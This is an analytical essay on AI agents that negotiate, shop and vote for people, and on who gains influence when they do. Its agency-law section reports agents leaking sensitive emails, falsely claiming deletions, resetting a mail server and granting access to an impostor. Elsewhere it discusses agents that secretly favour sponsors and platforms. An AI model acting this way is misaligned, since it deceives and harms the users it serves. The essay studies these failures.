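Krier's second safeguard requires any coalition that blocks a project to compensate the people who lose as a result. Kominers and Weyl propose a similar rule, under which each owner is entitled to a fixed share of the offer, and an owner whose objection changes the result pays a tax equal to the loss it causes the others. In the example, the other nine homeowners would each gain $30,000 from an offer of $500,000, so the tenth would have to pay $270,000 to stop the building. The tenth would lose only $50,000 from the deal and so would not pay the tax, and the building would go ahead. If the tenth stood to lose $350,000, paying the tax would make sense, and blocking the building would be better overall because the building's total harm would exceed what the developer is willing to pay.

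This solves the holdout problem by taking away the unconditional right to refuse. The tenth homeowner receives $50,000 for a loss of $100,000, although Krier presents pooling as a way to speak with one voice without surrendering property rights. Kominers and Weyl (2012) state in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* that rules that fully respect every seller's rights cannot solve the holdout problem. Still, the tenth homeowner may do better under Krier's scheme than in a planning dispute today, where the losers may get nothing.

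### Ten thousand residents and a factory

In one of Krier's examples, a factory wants to increase its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single, non-negotiable price for accepting the pollution. Krier compares the coalition to a union. If the coalition worked, the residents would gain relative influence as well as outcome influence, because the factory would have to deal with them as a group.

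Agents could plausibly make organising easy, but the coalition would still need a rule for setting its price. If every resident can refuse, there may be no deal. *Concordance among holdouts* (Kominers and Weyl, 2011) concludes that voluntary deals over public goods and public bads are impossible among large numbers of self-interested people. The air would then stay as it is, which suits the most reluctant residents but denies the others a payment they wanted. If a majority can bind everyone else, the coalition can make a deal, but a resident with severe lung disease may have to breathe dirtier air for a sum that satisfies healthier neighbours. City councils impose the same kind of loss, and most people accept that they may. But a coalition that can bind its members works more like a small government than a market, and their influence depends on its voting rules as well as on their agents.

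### Cheaper search and crowded markets

Most purchases need nobody else's consent, so agents can help with them without a coalition. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people don't enjoy watching an agent compile a price list for gas grills. They will use one because it decides better than they would, or because it decides about as well, or slightly worse, with far less effort. Someone who accepts a slightly worse grill in return for a free evening gives up a little outcome influence and may be right to do so.

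Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents early in markets where one side deals much more often than the other. Someone who buys a house once a decade faces professionals who deal every day, and an agent that draws on millions of transactions could narrow the gap. Agents could also stop firms from profiting when customers make mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't match their usage. And because an agent costs little to run, it can bargain with many landlords at once and start in January 2026 for a rental in summer 2027.

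Agents might also make better matching methods practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure that could pair applicants with jobs. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice, and this continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no applicant and employer would both rather have each other than the match they got, and applicants gain nothing by misstating their preferences. But the procedure needs full rankings, and few people would rank a thousand jobs. An agent that knew someone well could rank the jobs for them. Agents could also ask awkward questions, such as about maternity leave, without revealing anything about any one applicant, if every applicant's agent asked them.

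Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond to buyers' agents by making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it did not. Where products differ, better matching can even raise prices, because a buyer who has found the right product is less willing to take another. Buyers' agents also have to decide how much to reveal. If an agent tells sellers that its buyer wants large windows, they can suggest suitable houses, but they may also guess that she would pay more for one. Agents may therefore hide some preferences, which protects buyers but makes good matches harder to find. Shahidi and colleagues regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

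In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published discussion of their chapter, Rothschild argues that researchers too often compare agents with an all-knowing adviser, when the fairer comparison is with the person who would otherwise decide. That person may have little time and only a vague idea of what they want. An agent can help them work out their preferences, though its mistakes matter more once it also completes transactions. Rothschild also expects payments of less than a cent to become worthwhile when firms rebuild their services around agents. Krier's street would depend on payments nearly that small.

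Consumers' share of the gains may depend on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A borrowed agent may know the platform's stock better, but it can steer customers towards whatever the platform wants to sell. Rothschild expects consumers to end up with agents they control, but thinks large platforms will keep capturing a disproportionate share of the gains if they limit how outside agents can communicate with their services.

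### What effort reveals

A reader commenting on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute objected that some transaction costs are useful. A landlord can infer that someone who crosses the city to see a flat probably wants it, but can't infer this when an agent requests a hundred viewings in a second.

Job applications show what can happen when applying takes little effort. Employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, which describes a study by the economists Galdin and Silbert. They found that before language models arrived, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with tailored applications, but not afterwards. *Labor market signals* (2026), which draws on two field experiments, found that language models improved cover letters, especially those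 of weaker applicants, but did not bring them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using the software put more value on good letters written by people. Cover letters used to show both ability and interest in a particular job, and Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* describes AI as weakening both signals. However, Shahidi and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic help with applications significantly increased hiring. Early users may gain an advantage that disappears once everyone has the same help.

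Platforms can restore a cost to participating, for example by charging for each post, as Shahidi and colleagues suggest. Krier's street example already includes a cost, because a household that asks too much for its clean air loses the fee the truck would have paid. But a $50 fee is a greater burden on a poor resident than on a rich one, while a council meeting takes an evening from both. If agents flood the council with free objections and only payments count as evidence of concern, poorer residents could lose influence relative to richer ones.

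### An agent for every voter

Voting avoids that problem because every ballot counts the same. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving each citizen an agent that reads every bill and votes on it. Direct democracy is impractical in a large country because few people have time to read all the legislation and form a view on it. The agent would be trained on its owner's opinions, moral intuitions and spending priorities. Its owner would decide how much freedom to give it and could take over on any issue.

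Each person would still have one vote, but the agent would change how often people vote and who takes part. Someone who now chooses between parties every few years would have a say on each law, so politicians would lose a good deal of influence. Regular voters would also lose some relative influence, because people who now never vote would count as much as those who always do.

To guard against populism, Lavi would keep constitutional protections that are hard to change and use separate procedures for different kinds of law. Lavi's defence on privacy is less convincing. Lavi argues that armies and banks protect their secrets online, and that people care less about political anonymity than they used to. But a secret ballot also stops people from selling their votes and prevents employers or relatives from checking how they voted. An agent that stores its owner's political views would be an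 obvious thing for an employer to demand to see, even if the owner discusses politics openly on social media.

Krier imagines agents taking part in a continuous "liquid democracy", in which citizens can hand their vote on a particular subject to someone they trust. Krier would not want everyone's agents micromanaging nuclear safety or monetary policy, and admits that constant voting could let residents block even more building than they do now. In Krier's plan, payments would settle commercial matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes would settle community values such as neighbourhood character. Yet Krier uses payments to settle the dispute over the developer's ugly building, which is a question of neighbourhood character. Somebody has to choose the method for each issue, and that choice can decide the result, as in the town of five residents described earlier, where a bargain can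 remove smoke that a vote would keep.

### Representatives for people whose work is no longer needed

If AI takes over most work, people could lose the power that comes from employers and governments needing their labour, a danger known as "the intelligence curse" or "gradual disempowerment". In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, a post from May 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the problem would mostly go away if everyone had a capable and loyal AI representative before they lost that power. The representative could invest a person's savings as skilfully as large investors do, and could warn shareholders when they were losing control of a company, or voters when they were losing control of a democracy. To encourage such representatives, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their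 models, so that many firms could compete to offer the most loyal version. Separate restrictions would still have to stop people from using the models to make biological weapons.

Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the post and calls its proposals quick guesses. One reader asked what a representative could do for a worker with nothing left to bargain with. As in the bargain over smoke, even a perfect agent cannot make up for a weak starting position, so Greenblatt's plan depends on people using their votes and savings while these still give them influence. The same reader doubted that representatives would arrive in time, arguing that by the time an ordinary person's agent can outmanoeuvre a corporation's legal team, AI will already be good enough to make that person's work unnecessary. Another reader replied that the powerful do not act as one group, so some of them might defend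 a system of representatives that others attacked. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the researchers behind the idea of gradual disempowerment said that even fully loyal representatives might not solve important collective action problems.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Another difficulty is that bargains with governments are hard to enforce. A household can sue a delivery company that refuses to pay it, but no outside court can force a sovereign government to keep its word. Suppose a government expects to earn $10 million from a polluting plant, and the people living nearby would pay $15 million to keep it out. If they paid, the government could still approve the plant a year later. Because they expect this, they don't pay, and the plant opens even though a binding deal could have left both sides better off.

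According to the "political Coase theorem", people should agree on efficient policies however power is divided among them, provided that bargaining takes no time, effort or money. Krier credits the economist Daron Acemoglu with the main objection, that those who hold power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. The laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports this objection, since participants reached better results when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if some had more than others. AI agents make bargaining easier, but that alone does not help a government commit to its promises.

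Krier replies that public prices make expropriation easier to see and that automated audits could expose corruption. Both should help where voters or judges can punish the abuses these reveal. They help less where the government controls the auditors, or where it no longer needs its citizens' labour, which is the future Greenblatt wants to prepare for.

Lavi's proposal has the same weakness. Giving every voter an agent would require leaders who are powerful enough to build the system and restrained enough to give up that power once it works. Lavi calls this the most pressing worry about the model and answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that the system has at least a small chance of being adopted if somebody develops it, and none otherwise. That is a reason to build a prototype, but it does not make leaders more likely to adopt the system.

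## The view that influence passes to stronger parties and to the agents' makers

Krier, Greenblatt and Lavi mostly imagine agents that are loyal to their users and good at their work. Critics doubt both assumptions. A user with a loyal agent can still lose relative influence if a bank or government on the other side has a better one. An agent may also favour the company that made it, or a seller that pays that company, and the user can then lose outcome influence and retained control without noticing. Greater capability would help an agent against a strong opponent, but it would also make a disloyal agent more dangerous.

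### Loyal agents that face better ones

In June 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit asked what would happen if everybody had an AI representative fully loyal to them. Kulveit's answer begins with the fact that companies and states also pursue goals. Suppose, for illustration, that individuals now have 60% of the influence in the world, companies 20% and states 20%. The individuals' share would grow if only they got AI representatives. But companies and states will have AI too, and anyone who expects individuals to gain has to explain why companies and states would not have it.

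Companies and states can also pay for more computing, and a model often does better when it can work on a problem for longer. Someone who sues a large company today already faces a better legal team, and Kulveit thinks AI would increase that advantage. At present both sides think with human brains, so an outsider can sometimes outwit a company whose decisions are only as good as its best employee's ideas. Companies also lose information as it passes from one employee to the next. AI could remove both of these limits on companies, whereas a single person has no such internal friction to remove. Kulveit therefore expects an individual's cheap model to lose to the best model a corporation can afford to run.

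Companies have a further advantage in coordination, even if their agents are more numerous but no cleverer. A company can design its agents to share information and work towards one goal, whereas its customers' agents serve many people who want different things.

Suppose a landlord with 50,000 tenants spends $500,000, or $10 per tenant, on AI to draft a harsh clause about deposits and prepare to defend it in court. A tenant with a $2,000 deposit at stake might also spend $10 on an agent, which would have to challenge work that cost 50,000 times as much. The tenants could match the landlord by pooling their money, but they would have to agree on what to fight for, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

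Being able to walk away limits how much people can lose. In the bargain over smoke, a neighbour with an outmatched agent may pay $99 for clean air instead of $80, but a loyal agent that knows the smoke does $100 of damage won't pay more than $100. The neighbour loses relative influence but is still slightly better off than with no deal. A tenant who needs somewhere to live is less free to refuse, and nobody can opt out of a tax or a lawsuit. Kulveit's argument therefore seems stronger for courts and politics than for shopping.

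Kulveit does not claim to have shown that the side with more computing power always wins. There is no good theory of how differences in ability affect the terms of a bargain, and Kulveit's group cut its experiments on bargaining between AIs to almost nothing for lack of money. Other researchers have begun to measure how much users lose by relying on a weaker model. Kulveit also thinks people are better off with representatives than without them, since otherwise only companies and states would have any, but that people will also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

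This view draws on the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit helped to develop. According to the thesis, people could lose most of their influence even if AI improves slowly and no AI system tries to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people taking part. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, competition will push people out, and institutions will have less reason to look after them. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. For example, companies that have replaced their workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying against rules that would protect workers. Kulveit and his colleagues recommend AI representatives as a partial remedy, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

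### Cheaper computing and public agents

Krier replies that agents will become too cheap for wealth to matter much. Work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies, and a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. If so, few people would have to go without an agent, but richer parties could still have better ones. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper, a company that spends $1,000 on a dispute and a customer who spends $10 can each buy 100 times as much computing as before, but the company still gets 100 times as much as the customer. Phones are a poor comparison because spending more on a phone call doesn't improve it, while paying for more computing can improve an agent's work.

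How much the gap matters depends on the task. If $1,000 of computing was already enough to find every weakness in a contract, the customer can now find them all for $10, and the company gains little by spending more. Comparing broadband tariffs is probably like this, because the number of tariffs is limited. Litigation may be different, because each side has to answer the other's arguments. A reader of Krier's essay worried that ability might vary far more among AI agents than among people, and that the strongest agents could cheat the payment systems meant to enforce everyone's deals.

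Krier suggests that governments or charities provide a basic agent to people who cannot afford one, much as courts provide public defenders. Another option is a voucher, modelled on Swedish school vouchers, which people could spend on an agent of their choice. Krier would make the vouchers generous for legal representation, health care, education and democratic decisions, but would not subsidise arguments about garage parking or lawn ornaments. Somebody would have to decide which needs are essential, and Krier wants to avoid that kind of central planning, so Krier also considers giving everyone a basic allowance of computing to spend as they like, perhaps with extra support for legal and democratic purposes.

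These schemes would guarantee a minimum without limiting what anyone else can spend. A public defender ensures that a poor defendant has a lawyer, but a rich defendant can still hire a better one. A $50 annual voucher would also buy less relative influence each year if companies kept increasing their spending. And when a citizen appeals against a tax bill or a refused benefit, the government would be paying for its opponent's agent. Vouchers handle this conflict of interest better than a government-run agent, because the citizen chooses the provider. But if the gradual disempowerment thesis is right, a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour may lose interest in funding either scheme.

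An upper limit would require much more control. One reader of Kulveit's post proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI, adjusted to that citizen's values, and let these AIs debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. That reader accepted that this would work only if the government stopped people from using stronger AI outside the parliament. Another reader pointed out that even equally intelligent advisers would not make people equally influential, because the richest could follow strategies that require a lot of capital.

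If representatives can invest people's savings as skilfully as Greenblatt hopes, most people with savings could at least keep their share of the world's wealth. This challenges the premise that the biggest players will pull ahead. But the argument fails if large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones, and skilled investing would not help people who have no savings.

### Whether people's agents can join forces

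In reply to Kulveit's point about coordination, another reader argued that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators, so companies would not be the only ones able to coordinate well. In the landlord example, the tenants' agents could find one another, compare contracts and divide the cost of a legal challenge within minutes. That would also remove much of the landlord's spending advantage, because 50,000 tenants who pay $10 each can raise the same $500,000.

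The reply assumes that the agents share values. Tenants who all want their deposits back have enough in common, but faster communication won't settle a disagreement among residents about how much pollution to accept. A company, by contrast, can simply instruct its agents to agree. Kulveit also wants AI developers to prioritize abilities that help with coordination, so the two sides disagree partly about how much those abilities can achieve.

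People's agents might cooperate more easily if they all ran on the same model and could rely on one another to reason alike. But one company would then make the model behind all the tenants' agents, and the landlord might also be its customer.

### Agents with hidden principals

*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for parties other than the user whose interests an agent may serve, including advertisers and the companies that develop the model or the agent. In the broadband example, the customer might use an app from one company that runs on another company's model and gets its prices from a third company's database. Any of the three could make the agent favour a particular provider, while the customer may believe that the agent follows only the customer's instructions.

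Shadow principals may become more important as agents replace people on the web. Advertisers now pay websites to reach people. If agents do the browsing, advertisers may instead pay the companies that develop agents for influence over what the agents recommend. Stocker and Lehr expect people with technical skills and their own data to resist this influence better, because they can build or customise an agent. Most people can only change the instructions they give one. The better an agent serves someone, the more that person will trust it and the more harm it can do if it later acts against their interests.

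The models of delegation described earlier assume that the agent's bias has a fixed size and direction. With shadow principals, both can change. A company could release an agent with almost no bias, wait until people rely on it, and then sell influence over its recommendations. A price cap would still stop the agent from overspending, but not from choosing a worse contract at the same price.

Stocker and Lehr also see a link between hidden principals and unequal agents. In an ordinary shop, a poor negotiator pays the same price as a good one, because the price is on the shelf. If buyers' and sellers' agents negotiated every sale, each price would depend on who had the better agent. People would then have to spend money on their bargaining position, and much of it would be wasted because it would only cancel out the other side's spending.

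### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish two directions in which agents could develop. A platform agent belongs to a company such as Meta, Google or Amazon, or to one that wants to become a major platform, and works in that company's interest. An agent advocate acts only for its user, as a lawyer should for a client. It might run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that the user could see what it does and decide what data it keeps. Kapoor and colleagues treat these as two ends of a scale and expect the first successful agents to be close to the platform end, because the big platforms already have the users and the data, and have billions of dollars of AI investment to recover.

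Platforms that connect buyers and sellers set the terms for both, and this position can be valuable. Uber, for example, has information about both sides of a trip, while passengers and drivers each see only their own. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) cites University of Oxford research on 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' hourly earnings fell from over £22 to just over £19 after adjusting for inflation. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%. Uber said it did not recognise the figures, and a comparison of earlier and later years can't prove that the algorithm was responsible.

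A platform agent could have much more information about its user than a taxi app does. Kapoor and colleagues note that targeted advertising has little effect on most individuals because it relies on statistical guesses. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and diary would have a close friend's knowledge of that person, and could influence what they want as well as what they buy. It could also enforce the platform's rules by refusing requests the platform disliked.

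Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund open AI models and affordable computing to make agent advocates possible. A small company could build an advocate on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it would be in trouble if the supplier changed its strategy. Meta and Google release some open models, but are unlikely to let others use them to take revenue from their platforms. Kapoor and colleagues also want regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents and to make sure people can take their data to a new provider.

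Advocates would also need shared infrastructure. Each would carry a credential showing what it can do and who is responsible for it. Digital clearinghouses, similar to the systems that process card payments, would watch for fraud and collusion between agents. Users could also tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal ability, which might prevent a race to buy the strongest one. This is one of the few proposals that would protect a loyal but outmatched agent, but it works only if the stronger party needs the deal. A bank with thousands of other customers may refuse to use a weaker agent.

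Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company that starts out selling advocates may later find it more profitable to sell others access to its users. They also concede that many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient, just as they prefer the platforms' chatbots now, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. They answer that agents differ from earlier technologies because a small company can build one without persuading a platform's users to leave all at once. If the platforms allow it, the company's agent could visit several of them for a user and gather the results in one place.

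### Duties that human agents have

An estate agent who secretly takes a commission from the buyer can lose that commission and future clients. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, requires agents to put their clients first and makes them liable if they do not. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents cannot fulfil any of four duties in American agency law.

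| Duty | What the law expects of a human agent | A reported failure by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act only for the principal | Agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data after an outsider called the request urgent |
| Disclosure | Tell the principal what they would want to know | An agent said it had deleted some names that it still held in its current session |
| Care | Work as competently as others in the same role | An agent reset a whole mail server to delete one email |
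| Obedience | Follow the principal's lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones | An agent gave administrator access to someone who had faked a display name |

Some of these failures are errors that may become rarer as models improve. But the conflict of interest would remain even if an agent never made a mistake, because its maker could still train it to favour a partner or conceal a sponsor. Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which most of 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Riedl and Desai (2025) write in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists have neglected questions of loyalty and of how agents affect third parties, and that these gaps can have unintended effects when agents shop.

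Punishment gives human agents a reason to be loyal even when nobody is watching, but an AI agent has no savings, reputation or freedom to lose. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also doubts that fines or social disapproval would work on an AI agent. A court could punish the companies behind it instead, but Cheong and colleagues think a user would struggle to prove which of them caused the harm. One company may have trained the model, while another runs it and a third wrote the instructions the user never sees. These are strong reasons not to rely on the agent's own sense of duty, but weaker reasons not to hold the companies responsible. Cheong and colleagues themselves call for new rules that would divide liability among the companies.

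They do not want an agent to always obey its user, since it might then help with crimes. Krier agrees, and would put the law first, the provider's terms second and the user's wishes third. An agent goes against its user's wishes both when it refuses to help with fraud and when it hides a cheaper contract, but hiding the contract also earns its maker money. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what would stop providers from using their priority over users for profit.

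### Which shops let agents in

Online shopping companies disagree about whether to allow outside agents. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September 2026, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it entirely. Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon also said Muse broke its conditions of use by not identifying itself, according to The News International's *Can AI agents shop freely online?* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed Muse, according to Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026).

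Other retailers let agents do only some things. Walmart admits approved agents within limits that the customer sets, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). But when someone picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The same article reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion company Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout.

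A test of 200 websites found that about half of large retailers and popular brands did not let AI assistants complete a purchase, according to ifeng's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by The Next Web. Agents accounted for only 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. In one case, Muse failed to buy windscreen wipers from the car-parts chain AutoZone, waited 17 hours and then suggested that the user order them from Amazon themselves. The user could still get the wipers, but the agent had saved no time, and Amazon could still make the sale despite keeping agents out.

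Before it blocked Muse, Amazon had gone to court to keep out another agent. It sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon, but an appeals court suspended the order and then, on 4 August, overturned it. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends pictures of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Perplexity was unlikely to have broken the federal law against hacking. The court added that a ban "would impair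 consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

The ruling gives shoppers only limited help. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), McCarthy stresses that it is narrow. The court said that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue users, since they are the ones accessing its site. The ruling may also not cover every agent. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, so a court might decide that Meta is the one accessing the shop. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to make its website work for agents.

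Amazon has some good reasons to want control over agents on its site. Goldman notes that website operators need to fend off hostile software but tend to claim more power than they need. An agent that hides its identity makes it harder for a shop to investigate fraud, and the credentials that Kapoor and colleagues propose would deal with that complaint. But Amazon also earns money from advertisements that agents can ignore. Perplexity said the lawsuit was meant to suppress a rival that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

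Shoppers don't necessarily gain if the outside agent wins. Candelon and colleagues point out that someone who searches Amazon can see which results are sponsored and scroll past them. An agent returns only a short list, and the shopper can't see what it left out or whether a seller paid for a place. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so Muse is closer to a platform agent than to an advocate. A law that stopped shops from blocking agents would let Muse in along with any independent agents.

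As in the bargain over smoke, it matters who holds the right at the start. If shops may refuse agents, the makers of agents will have to offer them something for access, perhaps a commission or a promise to show the shop's products prominently. A large company can make such deals more easily than a small one that sells a loyal agent. Each deal also gives the shop some influence over what the agent recommends. If users have a right to send any agent, shops can demand less in return for access. They could still refuse to bargain with agents, because a seller with plenty of customers may find individual negotiations more trouble than they are worth.

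### Whether competition removes disloyal agents

Krier expects competition to solve most of the loyalty problem. Several companies already offer agents, and more can adapt existing models to make their own. Krier thinks users will find it easier to change agents than to leave a social network, where all their friends would have to move too. In such a market, "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned". A company would then have to serve its users well to keep them, whatever its other interests.

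The argument has some force where people can easily check the result. An agent that pays $70 for broadband when a neighbour's agent pays $58 will soon lose its users. But competition puts less pressure on an agent whose user would lose something by leaving. Suppose an agent could save its user $100 a year. A rival could eventually save as much, but would save only $70 in its first year, while it learned the user's preferences. The first agent could then give its partners up to $30 of that year's savings, and a user who looked only a year ahead would still gain nothing by switching. A right to transfer stored preferences to the rival would reduce the amount the agent could give away. Users who never find out about the missing money have no reason to switch.

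Competition also rewards agents for pleasing users, even when that doesn't serve the users' interests. Some people will prefer an agent that praises their choices to one that warns them that they are about to waste money. New agents can compete only if they can do their job. Shahidi and colleagues expect a good deal to depend on whether agents work within a single platform or across several. If each large shop admits only its own agent and a few partners, users can choose among agents, but most of those agents can't compare shops.

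Individual users can rarely tell whether an agent is disloyal, but organised testing can reveal it. In December 2025 the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative and the magazine Consumer Reports had 437 volunteers shop for the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. As Candelon and colleagues describe, a dozen eggs from one shop in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper, a difference no shopper could have discovered alone. Instacart said its price tests were limited and random and used no personal data, but it ended them within two weeks of the report. Testers could check agents in the same way, by giving many of them the same shopping list and comparing what they buy. They would need accounts with different histories, because an agent could treat a new user well and start favouring its partners once that user relied on it.

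## The view that taking part in politics cannot be handed to an agent

Much of the dispute so far has been about whether agents will be loyal and capable enough. Some democratic theorists think that people may lose something by delegating even to agents that are. Frazier, in *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, imagines a state that offers its residents "VoteGPT", a system that studies a voter's social media, tax returns and streaming accounts, builds a copy of the voter called a CivicU, and lets the copy fill in the ballot. Suppose also that a CivicU always votes exactly as the voter would have, and that she can overrule it. She still seems to have both outcome influence and retained control, and if she would otherwise have missed some elections, she has gained outcome influence.

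People seem to want more from political participation than accurate representation, though research on agents that represent them often treats accuracy as the main problem. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on AI copies of citizens, assumes that an agent can extend someone's participation once it represents their preferences accurately enough. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people help divide a budget among AI safety priorities, sometimes by joining a discussion and sometimes through an agent that interviewed them and then spoke for them. On a ten-point scale, participants rated taking part 7.6 and being represented 6.9. How accurately they thought the agent had represented them explained almost none of the difference. Some may simply have enjoyed the conversation, so the result does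 not show what they missed when an agent spoke for them.

Critics give three reasons why something might be lost when an agent takes part in politics for someone. People form their political preferences partly by arguing, so someone who stays away may have no settled preference to pass on. Taking part also builds the skills and organisations that political power depends on. And a decision may bind people legitimately only if they had the chance to give reasons and answer other people's. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) draw on all three to argue that AI should help citizens say what they think and understand one another, but should not speak for them.

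### What an agent would have to copy

An agent meant to vote as someone "would have voted" could copy her present view or predict the view she would hold after hearing from others. In the town of five described earlier, three residents gain $10 each from a factory whose smoke badly harms the other two. One of the three would vote to allow the smoke if asked today, but would vote against it if she went to the town meeting and heard the parent of a child with asthma. If her agent copies her present view, the town allows the smoke by three votes to two. If it predicts how the meeting would have changed her view, the town votes three to two against the smoke, and she finds that her vote has stopped it although she still wants her $10 and has heard nothing to change her mind.

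The prediction also depends on who else attends in person. If the child's parent also sends an agent, the conversation that would have persuaded her never happens, and her agent has to guess how it might have gone.

In *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987), the French political theorist Bernard Manin argued that people come to a debate with partial and conflicting wishes, not a complete set of preferences, and work out what they want as they listen. He therefore thought that a democratic decision gets its legitimacy from the process in which people form their wills, rather than from the wills they had beforehand.

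Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that the will of a whole group is even less settled. What people say they want depends on the options they see and on whether they answer in public. Even fixed preferences can produce different results under different counting rules. In their example, four of seven voters rank A first, B second and C third. Two prefer B, then C, then A, and one prefers C, then B, then A. If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, B beats A by nine points to eight. Even if seven agents reproduced these rankings perfectly, someone would still have to choose the rule. The example is therefore a reason to doubt any claim that agents have discovered what the people want, but not a reason to prefer people to agents, since seven human voters would have the same problem.

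### People who would not have taken part

Most people already take no part in political deliberation. A typical citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people discuss a public issue over several weekends, has 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues. Revel and Pénigaud report that only about 8 to 13% of those invited accept. A resident who would have voted on impulse, or not at all, gives up no deliberation by sending an agent. *Habermolt* (2026), which studies a platform where AI representatives deliberate, describes the main benefit as reaching people who lack the time or access to take part themselves.

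This is a good reply for people who would have stayed at home, but agents will also be available to everyone else. Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 residents usually come to meetings. If the other 900 send agents, more residents are represented and no one stops coming. If 60 of the 100 regulars then send agents too, the remaining 40 have far fewer people to persuade or learn from. Whether the town gains depends on how many regulars stop coming, and a count of the people represented would not measure that.

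Attendance figures also leave out much political argument. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished two tracks of democratic politics. On the informal track, people in cafés, unions, associations and newspapers raise problems and test reasons without having to decide anything. On the formal track, parliaments and courts turn the results into binding decisions and justify them to the public. Many people who would never attend a hearing argue about politics at work, and they may do so less once their agents vote for them.

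### Agents that make people think

An agent could also start an argument with its own principal. Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment by Enríquez in which a language model asked people to argue for their own position and gave them no new information. The participants' views became less extreme, apparently because they thought more about other perspectives. They felt as much in control as people in the other conditions.

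The budget study by Anthis and colleagues also counts against the idea that people stop revising their views once somebody else speaks for them. People who joined the discussion changed their own allocations by an average of 15.4 percentage points, and those who had an agent speak for them changed theirs by 13.9 points. Some of this change probably came from answering the same question twice, and a changed view is not necessarily a better one. The people who took part directly were talking to four AI agents, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when neighbours meet.

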